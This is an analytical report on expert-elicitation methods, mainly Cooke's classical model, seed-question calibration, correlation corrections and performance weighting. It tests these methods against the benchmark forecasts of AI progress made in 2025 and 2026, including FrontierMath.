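### Does skill on near questions carry over to distant ones?

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Researchers can rarely check this, because they usually turn to experts when no data on the targets exist. Colson and Cooke found that such data later became available in only two of 45 studies from before 2006, and in none of the 33 newer ones.

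Some studies use seeds that are close to the targets. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* used seeds closely related to the future resistance rates that experts had to forecast. A study of invasive species in North America's Great Lakes, described by Colson and Cooke, asked nine experts about fish catches, days spent fishing and similar quantities for 2006. The official figures came out after the interviews, and seven of the nine experts had calibration scores below 0.001. The targets included the same quantities in 2025, as well as what they would have been if ships had never brought in the invasive species. Researchers could in principle now check the predictions for 2025, but not the estimates for a world without the invasive species.

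Seed questions can cover the same subject as the target questions and still test a different kind of uncertainty. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (Barons and Aspinall, 2019), ten specialists estimated in July 2018 how much food prices would change by June 2020 if Britain left the European Union in March 2019. The seed questions were about past changes in food prices. They could show who understood normal price movements, but the UK had never left a trading bloc of that kind. The study's median forecast was a rise of about 6% with a trade deal and about 23% without one, a difference that came from a type of event no seed question had tested.

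AI seeds would have a similar weakness when the targets are years away. In the earlier illustration of growth in AI ability, an expert who allows for the noise but treats the growth rate as known will give 90% intervals that contain about 85% of outcomes three months ahead, but only about 19% three years ahead. Seeds that resolve in three months would hardly ever expose the mistake, because the expert's intervals at that range are 87% of the right width, and even with 30 seeds the test usually misses experts whose intervals are 80% of the right width.

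Near-term seed questions can also underrate an expert. Someone might be bad at predicting which company will release a model this quarter but have a sound view of how uncertain the long-run trend is. That person would score poorly because of something that barely matters over ten years. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of risk by 2100, but that comparison couldn't show which long-range estimates were right.

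Seed questions with longer horizons would help because they test how well experts judge the growth rate as well as the noise. Forecasts that experts recorded two or three years ago are already resolving and could serve this purpose, but few AI researchers have such a record, and those who do may have changed their methods since. A panel could also ask its experts for intervals on the same measure at three months, one year and three years. If the intervals barely widened with the horizon, the analyst would have reason to doubt the longest ones before they resolved.

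### A calibrated expert can fail every seed at once

The chi-square test treats each seed as a separate piece of evidence, which benchmark seeds rarely are.

In the extreme case, a single advance in training determines the outcomes of all ten seeds, so they all fall at the same percentile of a calibrated expert's forecasts and therefore in the same bin. Nine times out of ten this is one of the two middle bins, so every outcome is inside the expert's 90% interval. The calibration score is still only 0.001, because a high score requires the outcomes to be spread across the bins. The rest of the time, all ten fall in one of the tails and the score is practically zero, so the calibrated expert fails the test either way.

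Calleo's correction reduces the number of seeds in the formula to the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. It starts with the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between the places where the outcomes of seeds $i$ and $j$ fall within the expert's forecasts, measured after converting percentiles to a normal scale. The correlations determine a quantity called the design effect:

$$\bar\delta = 1 + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} g_m\,\kappa_m, \qquad \kappa_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \ne j}\rho_{ij}^{\,m}.$$

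The weights $g_m$ depend only on which percentiles the experts give. For the 5th, 50th and 95th, the first three values of $g_m/3$ are about 0.27, 0.21 and 0.15. The odd-numbered terms reflect surprises that shift all the outcomes in one direction, and the even-numbered terms reflect surprises that make them all more or less spread out. The effective number of seeds and the corrected score are then

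$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\bar\delta}, \qquad P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N_{\text{eff}}\,I(s,p)\right).$$

If the seeds are independent, every $\kappa_m$ is zero, the design effect is 1 and the score doesn't change.

Suppose every pair of ten benchmark seeds has a correlation of 0.6. The sum in the formula is then about 0.28 for each of the other nine seeds, so the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.28 \approx 3.5$, and the ten seeds carry about as much information as 2.8 independent ones. The underestimating expert in the worked example, whose outcomes fell 1, 2, 3 and 4, would now score 0.32 instead of 0.006, so the pattern could easily be bad luck.

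Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps. Twenty seed questions with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 3.6. Using more varied questions helps much more. Twenty seeds split evenly among five unrelated areas, with a correlation of 0.6 only within each area, would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. An AI panel could get closer to this by mixing benchmark scores with questions about chip sales, electricity use, company revenue and public opinion, although some of those would test knowledge less closely related to the target questions.

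### What the correction achieved

In one set of Calleo's simulations, every expert was calibrated, so about 5% of them should have scored below 0.05. The table shows the results under the strongest dependence in that set. The corrected figures come from simulating correlated outcomes many times and counting how often a calibrated expert would do as badly. This method is more accurate than the simple formula when there are many seeds.

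| Seeds | Worth about | Original scores below 0.05 | Corrected scores below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 14% | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 39% | 11% |
| 50 | 11 | 57% | 13% |
| 100 | 13 | 68% | 9% |

Without the correction, adding seed questions increased the rate of false failures because the test counted each question as independent evidence. The correction removed most of the false failures, but the rate stayed above 5% because the analyst has to estimate the correlations from the same few outcomes.

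The original score also penalized calibrated experts more if they knew less. An expert who sees an advance coming isn't surprised by its effects, so their errors are less correlated across questions. In one of Calleo's simulated panels, the average design effect was 1.45 for well-informed experts and 1.98 for less informed ones, who were more likely to fail even though they had honestly given wider intervals.

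Dependence between seed questions doesn't fully explain the poor calibration of real experts. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, and about 75% scored below 0.05 on the original formula. If every study had a design effect of 2, meaning that its seed questions gave only as much information as half as many independent ones, the share would fall to about 53%, which is still more than ten times the rate for calibrated experts.

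Existing software for the classical model can already apply the simple version of the correction. Its calibration power setting multiplies the number of seeds by a chosen fraction, and Calleo shows that the right fraction is $1/\bar\delta$. Hanea and Nane had advised using the setting only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. Within one study, analysts had no statistical basis for choosing the fraction and could have adjusted it until they liked the result. An estimate of the design effect provides that basis, as long as the analyst reports how they obtained it.

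### What the correction can't tell apart

To estimate the correlations, Calleo ranks the outcomes by their percentile in each expert's forecasts, then checks whether similar seeds have similar ranks. Seeds count as similar if they share attributes such as region, period or type of quantity. For AI, the attributes might be the skill a benchmark tests, the quarter the result appeared in and the company whose model set the record. Using ranks keeps an expert's general bias from being mistaken for correlation, because a bias that moves every outcome by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

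The same feature hides any surprise that affects all the seeds equally. If every benchmark result in a year falls toward the high end of an expert's forecasts, we can't tell from the data whether the expert tends to underestimate AI or AI had an unusually fast year.

A turbulent year can also scatter results far above and below what anyone had reason to expect, making every calibrated expert look overprecise. Calleo simulated such shared changes in spread with 30 seed questions. The original test rejected between 29% and 52% of calibrated experts, and the correction reduced this only to between 14% and 20%.

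The results also depend on a cap the analyst sets on how far correlations can extend across the seeds. Calleo uses the cap because correlations that span the whole set can't be distinguished from a general bias. In all three of the social-science studies Calleo examined closely, the estimate reached the cap. One expert in a study of terrorism and conflict had an original score of 0.015. The corrected score was 0.079 with the standard cap, 0.043 with a tighter one and 0.145 with a looser one. Grouping the seeds only by type of quantity gave 0.017. Whether this expert passes at 0.05 therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices, and Calleo recommends reporting the alternatives together.

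Correcting the test for correlation between seeds makes it fairer, but less able to detect overconfident experts. With 30 independent seeds, it detects 65% of experts whose intervals are 65% of the right width, but with 30 moderately correlated seeds it detects only about 34%, even if the analyst knows the correlations exactly. In Calleo's simulations, combined forecasts weighted by the corrected scores did about as well as those using the original weights, or slightly worse.

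Calleo suggests using outside information, such as earlier observations of the same quantities, to estimate how strongly the seeds move together. AI benchmarks saturate too quickly to provide much history, but a panel could keep the same experts and replace the benchmarks each year. If an expert's forecasts are too low in one year, the reason may be a surprise that affected many benchmarks at once, but that explanation is much less likely if the expert's forecasts are too low four years in a row.

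## Does weighting experts by past performance widen the combined forecast?

Weighting experts by past performance usually narrows the combined forecast. Cooke and co-authors have published scores for 78 studies that used the classical model, and performance weighting gave a more concentrated forecast than equal weighting in 72 of them. It gave a wider forecast in the other six, and in four of those the equally weighted forecast was badly calibrated.

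### From scores to weights

The classical model multiplies each expert's calibration score, $C_i$, by their information score, $I_i$, both measured on the seed questions. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off $\alpha$ gets no weight:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} C_i \times I_i & \text{if } C_i \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The analyst divides these products by their total so that the weights add up to 1, then uses the weights in a linear pool. Most of the weight goes to the best-calibrated experts, and information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

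The analyst chooses the cut-off by scoring the combined forecast as if it came from another expert. For each possible cut-off, they pool the experts who remain and score the pool on the seeds. They keep the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information.

An analyst could instead search for the weights that make the pool score best, but this can favor an expert with a worse record over one with a better record. Cooke and Goossens (2008) give an example in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, from a study of Dutch property rents. Three portfolio managers had calibration scores of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. Pooling the first and third would have scored higher than using the first alone or pooling the first and second, so the third manager would have displaced the second. A cut-off prevents this because admitting an expert means admitting everyone who is better calibrated.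 With the cut-off, the first manager received all the weight in this study.

A common variant calculates the information score separately for each question, so experts lose influence on questions where they give wide ranges. This helps if experts can tell which questions they know less about, but otherwise it pulls the combined forecast toward whoever is most confident.

### One narrow expert, two opposite effects

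Suppose three experts forecast ten benchmark scores as seed questions. Their 90% ranges are 40, 20 and 10 points wide, all centred near 50.

| Expert | Width of range | Outcomes in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| B | 20 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| C | 10 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 |

C is the most informative expert, but six of the ten outcomes fell outside C's ranges, so C would get only about 0.6% of the weight even without a cut-off. If the pool of A and B scores best on the seed questions, the cut-off removes C, and A gets about 80% of the weight and B about 20%.

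The effect on a new forecast depends on where C's range lies. The table gives the pooled 90% range for a new benchmark score if all three experts use normal curves of the same widths as before, and A and B centre theirs on 50.

| C's forecast is centred on | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 to 63 | 31 to 69 |
| 80 | 37 to 83 | 31 to 69 |

In the first row, C agrees with the others but is too sure, so removing C widens the pooled range from about 27 points to 37. In the second row, C disagrees with the others, and removing C narrows the range from about 47 points to 37 and cuts the chance of a score above 75 from 32% to 2%. This improves the forecast if C is wrong. But C's record shows only that C's ranges are too narrow, and C might still have a good reason to expect a high score.

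### Scores on the seeds that set the weights

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than both equal weighting and the best single expert in 27 panels. Equal weighting scored highest in only one. In 15 panels, performance weighting gave all the weight to a single expert.

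Performance weighting had the higher published information score in 42 of the 45 panels, and in the median panel the score was about 1.6 times as high. Calibration rose in 30 panels, fell in ten and stayed the same in five.

Some of the gains in calibration came from moving the centre of the combined forecast. In a study of how fast radioactive particles settle on dry surfaces, the equally weighted forecast was centred too low, with 13 of the 14 outcomes above its median. Widening it would have been a poor way to correct this. Giving all the weight to one expert raised the calibration score from 0.001 to 0.52 and made the forecast slightly more concentrated.

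Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the same scores for the 33 newer studies conducted from 2006 to March 2015. Performance weighting had the higher information score in 30 of them. These are the six exceptions from the two collections:

| Subject | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights | Information, equal weights | Information, performance weights |
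|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater transport | 0.05 | 0.70 | 3.16 | 3.01 |
| Radioactive particles in rain | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Dike failure | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Air traffic control errors | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Great Lakes invasive species | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Surgical procedures | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.69 |

Calibration rose in all six. This is expected when most panel members are overprecise but a few aren't, as in the Great Lakes study. Performance weighting can therefore correct thin tails, but only if at least one panel member's tails aren't thin. It didn't improve calibration in a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, for example, where the best expert, the equally weighted pool and the performance-weighted pool all had calibration scores of 0.0001.

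### Clemen's objection and the tests that followed

All these scores come from the same seeds that set the weights, which gives performance weighting an advantage. Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008 and proposed leaving out one seed at a time, recalculating the weights from the others, and testing the pool on the missing seed. In 14 of the older studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting nine times. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Williams and colleagues add that Clemen found the performance-weighted forecasts more informative but less well calibrated.

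In reply, Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, argues that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and deserve equal weight, so the pool gives tails a 50% chance. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. The same happens when a head is left out. Over all ten tosses, the pool's likelihood is about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

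The bias is real, but the example uses simpler weights than the classical model, so it doesn't show how much Clemen's result would have changed. Later tests mostly avoided the problem by holding back larger groups of seeds. Cooke split the seeds in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to test them. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) did the same with a larger set of studies.

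| Test | Comparisons | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed left out | 14 | 9 |
| Cooke, half the seeds held back | 26 | 20 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 20% held back | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 20% held back | 49 | 42 |

The five tests overlap, since the last row includes the studies in the row above it and the first three rows draw largely on the same older collection. Cooke, who devised the method, wrote or co-wrote three of the four more favourable tests. Lin and Cheng left out one seed at a time and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke question those results because the scores differ from those the standard software gives. Even so, the tests that held back larger groups of seeds all favour performance weighting.

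The advantage is much smaller on new questions, though. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the combined score for performance weighting was on average 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the seeds used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on the held-back seeds. The surgical study from the table of exceptions did worst. Its calibration had risen from 0.33 to 0.88 on the original seeds, but its combined score on held-back seeds was less than half that of equal weighting.

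### Narrower ranges, better centres, lower coverage

The combined score multiplies calibration by information, so a more concentrated forecast can score higher even if it is less well calibrated. On seed questions held back for testing, performance-weighted forecasts usually had higher combined scores than equal-weighted ones because they were more concentrated, despite being less well calibrated. In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, the average calibration score was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights. In Colson and Cooke's review, performance weighting had about three-quarters of equal weighting's calibration score and twice its information score.

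These reviews compare calibration scores rather than coverage, but one can be roughly converted to the other. Most of the studies have eight to 16 seed questions, which leaves two or three for each test. With two test questions, independent outcomes and no location error, a forecaster whose 90% ranges have 90% coverage will average a calibration score of about 0.56. An average of 0.54 implies about 88% coverage, and 0.43 implies about 75%. Three test questions give nearly the same results. Location errors and dependence between seed questions also lower the score, so the true coverage may have been somewhat higher.

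Information scores can be converted to widths in a similar way. The equally weighted forecasts in Colson and Cooke's studies had an average information score of 0.50. For a forecast centred at the midpoint of a 0-to-100 scale, doubling this score narrows the 90% range from about 43 points to 24.

| | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate width of the 90% range | 43 points | 24 points |
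| Approximate coverage on held-back seeds | 88% | 75% |

If the centres had stayed the same, that much narrowing would have cut coverage to about 61% under a normal curve. The estimated 75% suggests that better centres offset part of the loss. Eggstaff and colleagues, whose results Colson and Cooke summarise, provide more direct evidence. In 74% of 75 million predictions of held-back seeds, the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one. Those predictions overlap heavily, so their number is a poor guide to how certain the result is. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, which covers 530 experts, also favours performance-weighted medians. Medians of performance-weighted pools were a 65% improvement over a plain average of the experts' medians, compared with 46% for medians of equally weighted pools.

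So weighting experts by past performance usually makes the combined range narrower and better centered. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the forecast will be used. A planner who must choose one budget may accept more outcomes outside the range to get a better central estimate. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises should prefer equal weights in a typical study, since equal-weight ranges seem to have contained the true value nearly as often as stated. Cooke and Goossens themselves see no scientific objection to equal weights, as long as the combined forecast is acceptably calibrated.

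### Can an expert game the score?

Critics also object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule, under which experts do best by reporting what they believe. The score depends only on how many outcomes land in each bin, and an expert can manipulate those counts. Suppose an expert gives enormous ranges on eight of ten seeds, and on the other two gives one range that is obviously too high and one that is obviously too low. If the outcomes for the eight wide ranges are equally likely to fall above or below the medians, this expert's calibration score will average about 0.63, compared with about 0.44 for an honest, perfectly calibrated expert with ten independent seeds. The two deliberate misses can also be extremely narrow, which raises the information score.

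Cooke and Goossens reply that the weight as a whole, including the cut-off, is a proper score in the long run for average probabilities. If an expert who had answered many questions could then relabel the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, they would get the highest expected weight by choosing labels that matched their beliefs. But this guarantee applies to the whole set of answers, so it doesn't rule out the trick of giving absurd individual answers that produce the right averages. In practice a reviewer would probably notice, because the method requires analysts to publish the answers and scores.

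Cooke argues against the alternative of applying a proper score to each question and adding up the results, using an example of two invented weather forecasters. Each gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but gets the better quadratic score, a standard proper score, by 0.835 to 0.665.

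Most people planning a picnic would also prefer the second forecaster, who always leans toward the correct outcome. The quadratic score rewards both that ability and calibration, so an analyst who wants to know whether the stated tails can be trusted can't separate the two from the score alone.

### Different seeds, different weights

Small changes to the seeds can shift the weights a lot. In a European study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, one expert had 77% of the weight. When Cooke removed one of the 23 seeds at a time, that expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%. Cooke presents this as a reason to distrust Clemen's test, but it's also a reason to be cautious about any particular set of weights.

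A 2018 study of melting ice sheets is a more extreme case. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of its 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%. They conclude that such tests support the method in general but not any specific weighted forecast.

They also tested whether the differences between experts could be luck. For each of the 49 studies, they made 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the experts' answers to each question among the panel members. If no expert were consistently better than another, the real panel's average calibration would be expected to exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in about two or three studies. It did so in 20, so experts do differ consistently within a set of seeds. But if the seeds share a cause, an expert who was right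 about that cause would look consistently good, and might do no better on questions with a different cause.

Calleo examined how much such dependence could change the weights in 45 published studies. If the seed questions were only as informative as half as many independent ones, more than 5% of the weight would shift between experts in 44% of the studies, and a different expert would have the most weight in 9%. The weights are fairly stable because the same one or two experts usually rank highest. In one study of political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed question scored below 0.001 on calibration, but the method still gave one of them 98% of the weight.

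The optimised cut-off may be the least reliable part of the method. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds and tested the combined forecasts on new questions, scoring their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles (lower is better). With the optimised cut-off, the standard weights produced scores that were 94% to 101% of the equal-weight scores, which is little or no improvement. Without a cut-off, the range was 81% to 84%. Dropping the cut-off let three or four experts keep substantial weight instead of one or two.

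At least half of the experts in each of these artificial panels were calibrated, which is unusual. The result also conflicts with Colson and Cooke's finding that optimising the cut-off helped, although they measured this on the same seed questions they used to set the weights. An analyst can't remove the cut-off without losing the long-run guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't require any particular value. A low cut-off, fixed in advance, might keep most of the benefit.

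### Which track record should count for AI?

Choosing forecasters by their results is a simple form of performance weighting. Colson and Cooke compare performance weighting to the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters and in effect gave zero weight to 98% of its participants. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they gave lower probabilities than the domain experts to all four AI results that occurred. Weighting the tournament's participants by general forecasting record would have moved the combined forecast further from what happened.

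Seed questions about AI would be more relevant, but they wouldn't necessarily favour the domain experts, whose better central estimates apparently came with narrower upper ranges. Weighting experts on a single year of benchmark questions could also give nearly all the weight to whoever guessed right about one advance. The most optimistic forecasters' errors changed direction between 2025 and early 2026, so weights based on 2025 could have favoured the wrong forecasters in early 2026.

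As with expert C, someone who expects a sudden jump in AI ability, and says so with too much confidence, may do badly on the seed questions and lose all influence. The combined forecast would then lose the part of its upper tail that came from that person. An analyst who uses performance weights for AI should therefore also report the equally weighted range, and look at what the excluded experts said before relying on the narrower performance-weighted range.

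### Cooke weights for language models

Zheng and Zhang's *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (July 2026) applied a version of performance weighting to panels of language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and gave a probability for each option. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seed questions and tested the combined answers on the rest.

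In the main experiments, their "Cooke weighting" gives each model a weight in a subject proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on that subject's seed questions. A model that typically gave the correct answer 60% gets twice the weight of one that typically gave it 30%. Unlike Cooke's classical model, the method has no calibration test, information score or cut-off.

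With three strong models, the choice of weights made little difference on MMLU. With seven models of varying quality, it mattered more:

| Method, seven models | Accuracy on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Confident errors on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.5% | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Equal weights | 92.1% | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Cooke weighting | 94.3% | 87.8% | 1.8% |

A confident error is a wrong answer to which the panel gave more than 70% probability. Cooke weighting was more accurate than equal weighting on both tests, but on MMLU-Pro it made about as many confident errors as equal weighting did. Averaging several models had already made these errors rarer than with the best single model.

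Weighting also worked better when the seeds came from the subject being tested, provided there were enough of them. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to the three strong models and made them confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics questions was 67% with equal weights, 85% with weights based on all subjects together, and 89% with weights based on economics seeds alone. In the seven-model panel on MMLU-Pro, subject-specific weights from only five seeds per subject gave 85.9% accuracy, slightly below the 86.5% from pooling the seeds across subjects. With 50 seeds per subject, subject-specific weights gave 87.4%, compared with 86.8% from pooling.

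These results support choosing seeds from the same field as the target questions, at least when seeds are plentiful. They provide very little evidence on whether performance weighting would improve human forecasts of AI. The questions already had answers, so they didn't test forecasting, and multiple-choice options have no intervals or tails. A panel of AI researchers would also struggle to answer 50 seeds in each subject, whereas a language model can answer hundreds.

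## Would these methods have anticipated the benchmark surprises of 2025 and 2026?

In October 2026 Todd scored the forecasts that he, AI experts, superforecasters and company leaders had made over the previous year and a half. Nearly everyone's forecasts were too low. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed \$100 billion in July. Some misses were small. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd had made five formal forecasts of his own. Three of the outcomes fell inside his stated intervals and two were far above them.

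No published study appears to have applied seed questions and performance weights to forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Zheng and Zhang come closest, but their panels were language models answering exam questions. The calculations below are therefore reconstructions, made with hindsight from published forecasts, with assumptions to fill the gaps. The three cases were chosen because the forecasts looked bad afterwards, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

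### FrontierMath: a good first year and a bad second one

In its first survey, in mid-2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the highest score any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by each of three dates. It gave them a baseline of 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had reached in April. The table shows their answers, as reported by Murphy and colleagues. The three percentile columns give the median expert's answer for each percentile, and the last column shows how much the experts' central forecasts differed.

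| Date | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Middle half of experts' medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23% | 31% | 41% | 27% to 38% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 41% to 70% |
| End of 2030 | 52% | 75% | 93% | 60% to 90% |

In December 2025 OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an unremarkable result at about the 74th percentile of the median expert's forecast. By September 2026, according to Todd, the best score was 94%, above the experts' 75th percentile for 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that the model scored 98% on the harder Tier 4 problems, which the LEAP question left out.

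Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The first date may be a mistake, since the LEAP question used 1 January 2026 and had no date at the end of that year. If the 32% was for January 2026, it was only 8 points too low.

### What pooling would have done

How much probability did the panel give to a score of 94% or more by the end of 2027? The paper summarises the experts' answers, so a pool has to be rebuilt from a stand-in panel. On the logit scale, where 55% is 0.20 and 94% is 2.75, suppose the experts' medians follow a normal curve centred on 0.20. A standard deviation of 0.89 matches the reported spread of medians. Suppose also that each expert is as uncertain as the median expert, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.99 within each forecast. The linear pool then has

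$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.89^2} \approx 1.33,$$

and 94% is $(2.75-0.20)/1.33 \approx 1.9$ standard deviations above its centre.

The table compares this thin-tailed version with one in which each expert's distribution has heavier tails (a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, also on the logit scale). Both versions match the same quartiles.

| Chance of 94% or more by the end of 2027 | Thin tails | Heavy tails |
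|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.5% | 3% |
| Quantile averaging, in logits | 0.5% | 3% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 3% | 5% |

The beta curve that LEAP fits to bounded quantities puts the median expert's chance at about 1%. Quantile averaging does not raise the chance because it discards the disagreement between experts. With thin tails, the linear pool raises the chance about sixfold, but only to 1 in 36.

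Those figures understate the panel's error, because the score arrived more than a year before the end of 2027. LEAP didn't ask about September 2026, but interpolating between the forecasts for the ends of 2025 and 2027 gives a median of about 39%. The chance of reaching 94% by then is less than 1 in 3,000 in the thin-tailed pool and about 1 in 100 in the heavy-tailed one.

The median expert's interval would have had to be twice as wide, in logits, to put 94% at the 90th percentile of the forecast for the end of 2027, and 3.3 times as wide to put it there in the forecast for September 2026. The worst quiz and stock-market results would justify roughly doubling the width, but nothing in the panel's record up to January 2026 justified more than tripling it.

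### How far performance weights could have moved it

A linear pool is an average, so no performance weighting could have raised it above the most bullish expert's forecast. The next table shows the result of giving all the weight to one expert at a time, with experts ranked by their median for the end of 2027.

| Expert who gets all the weight | Thin tails | Heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile (median of 41%) | 0.1% | 2% |
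| Upper quartile (median of 70%) | 3% | 6% |
| Top tenth (median of 79%) | 8% | 10% |

Even with the luckiest choice, the chance is about one in ten. To do better, the method would have had to pick one of the few panelists who expected near-saturation by 2027, or someone whose intervals were much wider than the median expert's.

Seeds from 2025 would probably not have done that. The FrontierMath result for that year was well inside most experts' ranges, so it would have been an ordinary outcome for cautious and bullish experts alike. On other benchmarks, forecasters in the AI Digest survey were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. A year of results also contains few independent tests, and Calleo shows that the standard calibration score is too harsh on experts when seeds move together. Weights fitted to 2025 could have produced almost any forecast between those in the table.

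An elicitation protocol had a better chance, because the panel's forecasts were visibly in tension with the recent trend. If the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 19% at the start of July 2025, when the panel was forecasting, it was rising by 3.9 logits a year. The experts' medians imply a rise of 1.3 logits a year for the rest of 2025, 0.5 in 2026 and 2027, and 0.3 after that. The typical forecast therefore had progress slowing to a third of its recent pace within months, and to an eighth in the following two years.

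Some panelists did expect progress to slow. One wrote that the fastest progress was over and scores were nearing the flat part of the curve, which is hard to justify at 19% unless the benchmark has a low ceiling. Another argued the opposite, that gains of about 5 points every couple of months would speed up as scores approached 50%. A facilitator could have shown both of them the implied slowdown and asked whether they meant it. The published survey method has panelists write rationales, but it doesn't describe a round in which they respond to each other's.

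### A simple trend, and why it's less impressive than it looks

Suppose a forecaster had ignored the experts and continued the rise in a straight line on the logit scale. If the score is $p_0$ at the start and $p_1$ after $m$ months, the forecast for $k$ months later is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(p_1) + \frac{k}{m}\left[\text{logit}(p_1) - \text{logit}(p_0)\right].$$

Given 2% in November 2024 and 19% in July 2025, the rule gives 96% for September 2026. The actual figure was 94%, and none of the expert methods above gives a forecast close to that.

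The result depends heavily on the date the forecaster assigns to the 19% score. The panel saw it as the current record in mid-2025, but o4-mini had reached it by 16 April. The table shows the same rule applied from several starting points, including a score of about 1% from June 2024.

| Points used | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in November 2024, 19% in April 2025 | 94% | 99.9% |
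| 2% in November 2024, 19% in July 2025 | 62% | 96% |
| 2% in November 2024, 19% in mid-August 2025 | 44% | 89% |
| 1% in June 2024, 19% in April 2025 | 77% | 98% |
| Actual score | 40% | 94% |

Every version of the trend line was too high for the end of 2025, by between 4 and 54 points. The experts' median missed by 9 points. Anyone comparing the methods in January 2026 would have had good reason to prefer the experts to most of the trend lines, and to adjust the trend forecasts downward shortly before they proved accurate.

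Two points are also too few for a reliable trend. The 1% from June 2024 represented about three problems out of 290, so one more or one fewer would visibly change the slope. The result depends on whose scores are counted. OpenAI's own tests had put o3 at about 24% in December 2024, so a forecaster who included company results would have seen no improvement, or even a decline, over the next four months. Another possible rule, a straight line in percentage points from 2% to 19%, reaches about 52% by September 2026. The logit line was a sensible choice in advance because scores on other benchmarks had followed S-shaped curves, but it seems obvious only in hindsight.

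The trend does show that the high outcome was foreseeable as a possibility. A method that gave it less than a 1% probability left out a simple extrapolation from the numbers on the questionnaire.

### The benchmark changed while the question was open

The 94% is a score on a different version of the test from the one LEAP asked about. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another five. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had warned that an AI-assisted review was finding fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

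Forecasters had been working with a far lower error rate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* repeats the estimate from the benchmark's release that 7% of problems had errors. It also puts a ceiling of about 70% on the share of problems that the models of the time could solve between them, even with many attempts.

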